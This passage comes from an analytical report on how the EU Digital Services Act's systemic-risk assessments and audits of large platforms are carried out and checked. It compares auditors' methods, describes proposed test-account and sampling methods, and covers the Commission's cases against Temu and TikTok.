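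X refused to follow FTI's recommendations on Articles 34 and 35. It cited the investigation, uncertainty about what the duties require, and the risk that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the second round it replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Albert suggests that X chose BDO because it could expect BDO to do this. The timing is consistent with that but doesn't prove a motive, and the DSA allows companies to change auditors. X's second audit no longer contained negative conclusions on these duties, though BDO had not established that X had fixed the problems.

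### Three duties compared

The most detailed comparison of audit methods, *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026), examined the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on only three DSA duties, all involving algorithms. Two researchers read each report in full, and the team recorded the methods and evidence the auditor described for each duty.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
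|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the service recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Confirmed that the option existed and was easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole audit period |
| Show minors no advertising based on profiling | Reported "reasonable accuracy" in telling minors from adults, without figures | Accepted the age that users state | Did not examine how TikTok determines age |
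| Target no advertising with sensitive data, such as health or religion | Checked that advertisers cannot select such categories | Noted that the data controller was responsible by contract | Tested whether the system blocks forbidden keywords |

The same legal duty led to quite different checks. None of the checks on sensitive data could show whether advertisers reach the same people indirectly, for example through interests common among patients with a certain illness. The reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although the two services have different users.

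Solarova and colleagues also noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted the limits of its evidence, while YouTube received favourable ones based on claims that EY did not support with figures. If this were a general pattern, it would reward auditors for not disclosing the limits of their evidence. Four reports by two firms are too few to establish such a pattern. The researchers also saw only the public versions, and EY may have put its accuracy figures in a confidential annex. The comparison is weaker still on minors, because KPMG's disclaimer concerned the general duty to protect them, not the ban on profiling.

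### Proposals for direct tests

Solarova and colleagues want auditors to add tests with simulated users. To check the ban on profiling minors, they would set up automated accounts for two groups, aged 14 to 17 and 18 to 25, with the same mix of interests, countries and genders. The accounts would first watch videos on their assigned interest, such as gaming or fitness, and then use the platform for up to an hour a day over 20 days. If the platform did not show the minors' accounts significantly fewer advertisements matching their interests than it showed the adults' accounts, the researchers would conclude that it was profiling minors.

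That last step is not justified, because a small test can miss a real difference between the groups, and a platform that obeys the law would then be wrongly accused of breaking it. Still, the design measures what a platform shows people, which most of the first audits did not. The researchers acknowledge that such tests are technically difficult, that automated accounts behave less naturally than people, and that similar earlier studies have often been hard to repeat.

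Sekwenz and colleagues propose that auditors sample the content itself. An auditor would draw a separate sample for each risk, divided by language, country or type of content so that it doesn't miss smaller groups. For a risk to elections, the sample would have to cover the weeks before a vote. At least two people would then classify each item independently, using a codebook based on the relevant laws or, for risks that don't involve illegal content, on categories made for the purpose. The auditor would measure how often they agree, and a team of experts would settle disagreements.

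A sample of content taken before moderation shows what people try to post, while one taken afterwards shows what users may see. With both, an auditor could estimate how much harmful content a platform's moderation misses and how much lawful content it removes.

The first audits fell far short of this. KPMG mostly drew random samples, which were larger where the risk was higher, while Deloitte also chose samples using its own judgement. Neither explained its choices in enough detail for others to repeat them. Snapchat's own risk assessment was more precise than most audits. It described daily random samples and gave a margin of error for its estimate of how much content broke the rules.

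Sekwenz and colleagues have not tried their method on a platform, so its cost and reliability are unknown. The method also suits some risks better than others. A sample of videos can show how common incitement to violence is, but not whether autoplay or late-night notifications keep children awake.

### Later rounds

Companies published the second round of audits in late November and early December 2025. Of the 19 services audited in both rounds, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors. Compact counts 23 services in the second round, of which 19 received a negative overall opinion. Stripchat's was positive and Snapchat's was positive with comments.

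The conclusions on individual duties look better. Compact reports that positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79% and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%, based on figures from KPMG, one of the auditors. Part of this may be real progress, since companies had a year to correct errors. But the shares of positive, commented and negative conclusions add up to 100% in both years, so they seem to leave out duties on which the auditor gave no conclusion. If so, BDO's lack of conclusions about X would lower the share of negative conclusions. The figures also cover all DSA duties, so they don't show whether audits of systemic risk improved.

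For the third round, covering 2025 to 2026, Compact expected auditors to have more material to draw on. The audits cover the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation for the first time, for companies that have signed it. The Commission's guidelines on protecting minors, published in July 2025, give auditors an outside standard to compare with a company's own benchmarks. The guidelines do not accept a user's stated age as sufficient, a definition EY had accepted from Meta in the first round. But they are not binding, so a company can still defend a different benchmark, and its auditor must decide whether to challenge it.

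## How ECAT and the Commission check the reports

ECAT exists to help the Commission test companies' claims, but little is public about what it has done with any particular company's report. Other evidence comes from a guide to investigating platforms' algorithms, published by researchers at the JRC, and from the Commission's cases against Temu and TikTok, which show what the Commission expects from a risk assessment.

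### Four types of study

The guide, *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2025), reviews research on algorithm audits, which are investigations of the harm that algorithms may cause. Its five authors started with about 300 studies and chose 40 to read in full. They presented the results in June 2025 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. *Auditing the Algorithms* (2025), a news article on ECAT's website, summarises the review. All five authors did the work at the JRC but published it as their own view, not the Commission's. The guide is therefore not an official procedure, though it is the closest thing to a published ECAT method.

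Earlier reviews mostly sorted audits by how researchers got their data. Panigutti and colleagues sort them by purpose, into four types.

A *risk-uncovering study* looks into a problem that somebody has come across by chance. For example, users of Booking.com noticed that the site seemed to inflate low review scores. They tested this by trying out different scores, then changed how they wrote reviews to warn others. Journalists at the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg used automated accounts and interviews to investigate more systematically whether TikTok was drawing children into "rabbit holes" of harmful videos. Such studies can find risks that a company has missed or left out. But the evidence may be only a few people's experiences, which can't show how common the problem is.

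A *reverse engineering study* tries to work out how an algorithm behaves without seeing its code. Researchers change one input at a time and compare the results. In one experiment on TikTok, researchers set up pairs of matching accounts and varied the language, the location or what the account did. Following other accounts had the strongest influence on the recommendations. Researchers who know part of the system can test individual steps. For example, one team ran its own advertisements on Facebook to check the explanations Facebook gives users for seeing an ad. An auditor could use this type of study to find out which inputs affect recommendations and check whether a platform has described its recommender system correctly. The study would not show whether the recommendations harm anyone.

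An *interface design study* examines what a service's layout and buttons encourage people to do. Experts may analyse screenshots, interview users or watch them in a laboratory. In YouTube's comment section, for example, the comments with the most engagement rise to the top and a downvote does not cancel an upvote. Researchers who studied this design concluded that it rewards provocative comments. The evidence from such studies is mainly qualitative, so experts can use it to identify a suspicious feature but not to measure its effect.

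A *risk-measuring study* quantifies the risk. The researchers choose an outcome, such as the number of harmful videos recommended, and a possible cause, such as how long a user watches similar videos. They then have to rule out other explanations, label the content and test the results statistically. They can run an experiment or analyse past data. In one experiment, automated accounts watched YouTube videos that promoted or debunked conspiracy theories, and the researchers counted the misinformation in the recommendations that followed. This type of study is the most directly relevant to Articles 34 and 35. It is also the most demanding, and it usually builds on earlier studies that identified the risk and the inputs to control.

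None of the four types requires a particular data source. Panigutti and colleagues describe six sources that outsiders use, and most of the studies they read combined several.

| Source of data | Advantage | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's programming interface (API) | Standard access to data on the platform's servers | The platform decides what to provide, and may give only totals |
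| Scraping public pages | Does not depend on the company's willingness to share | Terms of service may restrict it, and changes to the page layout can disrupt it |
| Data donated by users | Records what real people saw | Volunteers may be untypical, and their privacy needs protection |
| Surveys and interviews | Detailed accounts of users' experience | Answers may be biased and reveal little about the algorithm |
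| Test accounts ("sock puppets") | Allow controlled comparisons | Imitating real people is difficult |
| Test accounts that also publish content or ads ("carrier puppets") | Test how the system handles that content | May affect real users |

The DSA adds other sources, including a public database of moderation decisions, archives of advertisements, and access to non-public data for researchers approved by a national regulator.

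The review is least helpful about the Commission's own situation, because nearly all the research it covers comes from people outside the companies, while the Commission can order a company to hand over internal data and explain its algorithms. As the review states, it could not include the companies' internal audits. It does mention A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions of a feature to different groups of users and compares the results. A regulator that obtained these results might learn more from them than from any number of test accounts.

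### A worked test of protection for minors

Suppose a platform says in its risk assessment that its recommender system protects minors from videos promoting extreme dieting. The figures in this example are invented.

An investigator opens 100 accounts with a stated age of 15 and 100 with a stated age of 25, all in the same country and on the same kind of phone. A script makes every account watch dieting videos to the end and skip most other videos. After a week, the investigator records the next 200 videos that each account receives, or 20,000 for each age group. Two people who can't see the account's age then decide which videos promote extreme dieting.

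They find 1,200 such videos in the adults' feeds (6%) and 800 in the teenagers' (4%). The teenagers received a third fewer, which supports the platform's claim. But the videos in one feed are not independent, so the investigator has to compare accounts rather than videos. If the share varies between accounts with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 2-point gap runs from about 0.6 to 3.4 points. Treating the videos as independent would give an interval of 1.6 to 2.4 points, which is far too narrow. The platform probably does treat minors differently, but the investigator can't tell from this test by how much.

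The comparison with adults also answers only part of the question. Suppose another group of teenage accounts watches videos at random, and only 0.5% of its recommendations promote extreme dieting. A teenager who shows an interest in dieting then gets eight times as many of these videos as one who doesn't. The recommender system therefore increases minors' exposure, even though they are safer than adults. The comparison between the two teenage groups matters more because Article 34 is about the risk to minors, not whether they are safer than adults.

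The average can also be misleading. If ten of the 100 teenage accounts received 19% and the other 90 about 2.3%, the average would still be 4%, with the same standard deviation. The investigator would need to examine those ten accounts, because a rabbit hole affects some users far more than others.

Test accounts may not show what real teenagers see. Teenagers may lie about their age and get the adult feed. If the platform guesses age from behaviour, test accounts that all behave identically may not trigger a protection that works for real children. The test also doesn't show how many children watch videos the way the script does. To find out, the Commission would have to ask the platform for its own records, such as the number of minors whose feeds contained more than a certain share of dieting videos.

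### ECAT's part in real cases

It is hard to tell from public documents whether ECAT has run a test like this on a platform's claim. When ECAT launched, the Commission called its expertise crucial for analysing risk assessments. ECAT's article on the JRC review explains how the four types of study could support the DSA, but does not mention reviewing any company's report. The Commission did not name ECAT in its announcement of the Temu fine or in its short notices of the findings against TikTok and Temu in November 2026.

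This omission is only weak evidence that ECAT was not involved, since ECAT is part of the Commission and a press release need not list every unit that worked on a case. Still, it leaves no good basis for crediting ECAT with the findings described below.

The Commission is open to a similar criticism about audits, because it has set rules for how auditors must work but does not publish how it evaluates their reports. Outsiders so far can't tell whether it accepts samples of 25 items, or auditors' refusals to give an opinion on duties under investigation. In the Temu case, the Commission's public list of evidence includes two risk assessments but no audit report, though the list is not exhaustive and the audit may have played some part.

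The Commission has a reason to keep some of this secret, since a company that knew which tests were coming could prepare for them. That reason applies more to the details of an open case than to general standards. If auditors knew which methods the Commission had found inadequate, they could improve them before the next audit.

### The Temu decision

On 28 May 2026 the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million, the first time it had found a breach of the duty to assess systemic risks. The law firm Slaughter and May's briefing *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under the DSA* describes the fine as the second under the DSA and the largest up to then. The first, a €120 million fine on X in December 2025, concerned other duties.

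The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes three faults in Temu's 2024 risk assessment. Temu relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. It seriously underestimated how often shoppers in the EU were likely to come across illegal products. It also did not properly assess how its design could spread those products, including through its recommender system and product promotion by influencers.

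For the second fault, the Commission also used evidence from outside Temu's documents. An independent testing organisation bought products on Temu for the Commission, a method known as mystery shopping. A "very high percentage" of the chargers failed basic safety tests. A "high percentage" of the baby toys posed a risk of medium to high severity, because they contained too much of certain chemicals or had parts that could come off and suffocate a child. Data from customs and product safety authorities also showed high rates of non-compliance in the categories they had tested.

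The announcement omits the percentages, the number of products tested and how the testers chose them. The results therefore can't be used to estimate the share of illegal products on Temu as a whole, especially as chargers and baby toys are categories where one would expect safety problems. But the Commission could establish the breach without that estimate by showing that evidence about Temu's own products was available and pointed to a much larger risk than Temu had reported.

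The third fault differs because the announcement reports no test of how far Temu's recommender system promotes illegal products. The Commission criticised Temu for not examining this risk properly. This makes the duty easier to enforce because the Commission can prove an assessment inadequate without first measuring the harm.

Temu rejected the decision in a statement carried in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission imposes €200m penalty on Temu under DSA*. It called the fine disproportionate and objected that the decision concerned its first assessment, which it said did not reflect its current systems. It also said it had since improved its risk assessment and user protection. The complaint about timing has some merit, since the Commission opened the case in October 2024, published preliminary findings in July 2025 and took another ten months to reach a decision.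 But later improvements don't undo the original breach, and the Commission also used an interim assessment from 2025 as evidence. It is harder to judge from outside whether the fine was disproportionate, because the Commission's announcement named the factors it considered (the nature, gravity and duration of the breach) but did not include the calculation.

Tar and Crofts (2026) reported on 17 August, in *Temu companies appealing €200m EU fine*, that two companies behind Temu, PDD Holdings and Whaleco Technology, have challenged the fine in court. The case could give the EU's judges their first chance to decide how thorough a risk assessment must be, a question they did not have to settle in Amazon's challenge to its designation.

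The appeal did not stop the follow-up. Temu had until 28 August to submit an action plan, on which the Board then had a month to give its opinion. On 26 October the Commission accepted the plan. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026), Temu promised to:

- analyse the risks of its own platform;
- use "reliable metrics" to measure whether its measures reduce them;
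- assess the limits of its content moderation;
- examine whether its recommender systems spread illegal goods;
- examine how sellers manipulate its features to promote such goods.

Temu also has four months to produce an interim risk assessment covering the six months to 30 November 2026. The promise about metrics matters beyond this case because Article 34 prescribes none, and the Commission has now accepted a plan that includes them as a remedy for a poor assessment. However, the plan binds only Temu, and no reported term requires the company to publish the figures.

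On 17 November the Commission turned to Temu's mitigation measures. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* calls Temu's product checks and seller penalties ineffective and its content moderation weak. The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026) gives the details. Temu asks sellers for safety test reports on only a very small share of products, and often does not check the reports it gets. It classes toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but does not prioritise them for physical checks. The number of human moderators has not kept up with the number of listings. Sellers who lose one store can keep selling through others.

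The check on high-risk products is particularly useful because it compares a company's own ranking of risks with where it spends its effort. An auditor with access to the company's records could make the same comparison without independently judging how dangerous each product is.

These findings are preliminary, and Temu can inspect the file and reply before the Commission decides. After the May decision, Jahangir (2026) noted in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* that the Commission was also still investigating addictive design, the transparency of Temu's recommender system and researchers' access to data.

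### The findings against TikTok

In the TikTok case, the Commission is applying the same articles to harms that are harder to test for than a faulty charger. In 2026, it has issued three sets of preliminary findings on TikTok's design and protection of users.

The first, on 6 February, concerned addictive design. The Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommender system. It found that constantly rewarding users with new videos could put them into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*), and suggested that TikTok change the app's design. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to contest them. If its parent company, ByteDance, reached the $186 billion in turnover it reportedly hoped for in 2025, the maximum fine would be about $11 billion.

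Findings on the protection of minors followed in July. On 6 November the Commission added findings on the "rabbit hole" effect of the "For You" feed, TikTok's main stream of recommended videos. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. This can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. According to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026), the Commission found that TikTok had not adequately assessed this risk under Article 34 and that its mitigation measures fell short of Article 35.

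Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that in its own risk assessments TikTok had identified some of the problems but, in the Commission's view, had failed to analyse them properly or set up suitable safeguards. If the Commission confirms this, companies will have to do more than name a risk to comply. They may also become more reluctant to name risks, since an admission can help the Commission's case. The Temu decision should discourage that, because the Commission punished Temu for underestimating a risk.

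Officials told journalists that the November findings were the first time EU regulators had directly challenged the engagement-based recommender system of a major social media platform. That depends on whether one counts the February findings, which covered TikTok's recommender system as one of several addictive features. The November findings are more focused and concern the basic way the feed works rather than a setting that TikTok could easily switch off.

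Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, points out that the Commission's preliminary findings closely echo two studies by Amnesty International, which documented how TikTok's feed drew children interested in mental health towards depressive and suicidal content. Amnesty published the first study in November 2023, three years before the Commission's findings. A risk can therefore be publicly known for years before the regulator reaches even a preliminary view, though the resemblance doesn't show that the Commission relied on Amnesty's work.

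Dittmer wants binding design rules for the whole industry, and Isola sees implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds. Both views are reasonable. A final decision would be a warning to TikTok's competitors, but the Commission would still have to prove its case against each of them separately. TikTok can still respond to all of the 2026 findings.

### The Board's yearly reports

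Companies also need guidance on what a good assessment contains, and the yearly reports that the European Board for Digital Services prepares with the Commission could provide it. The first appeared in November 2025 and the second in July 2026. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) describes how regulators spent a year reviewing the companies' risk assessments and audits for the first report to find the most prominent and recurrent risks.

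The reports do not judge whether any company has complied with the DSA. This is easy to defend, because a verdict from the Board could prejudge an open case. The reports also do not name best practices for mitigating risks, which is harder to defend because Article 35 calls for them. In the first report, the Board instead promised an overview of "certain risk mitigation practices". It may have worried that a company under investigation would cite the Board's praise as a defence. But companies that read about a measure in the report do not learn whether regulators think it works.

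Researchers at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin criticised the first report in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026). They compared it with the first two rounds of risk assessments, mainly those of social media platforms. They argue that the Board must examine the companies' assessments critically and draw on in-depth analyses by academics and civil society. Otherwise, a summary of the risks companies report most often may leave out those they report badly. For example, a reader relying on Temu's assessment would have thought illegal products much rarer on the site than the Commission's tests suggested.
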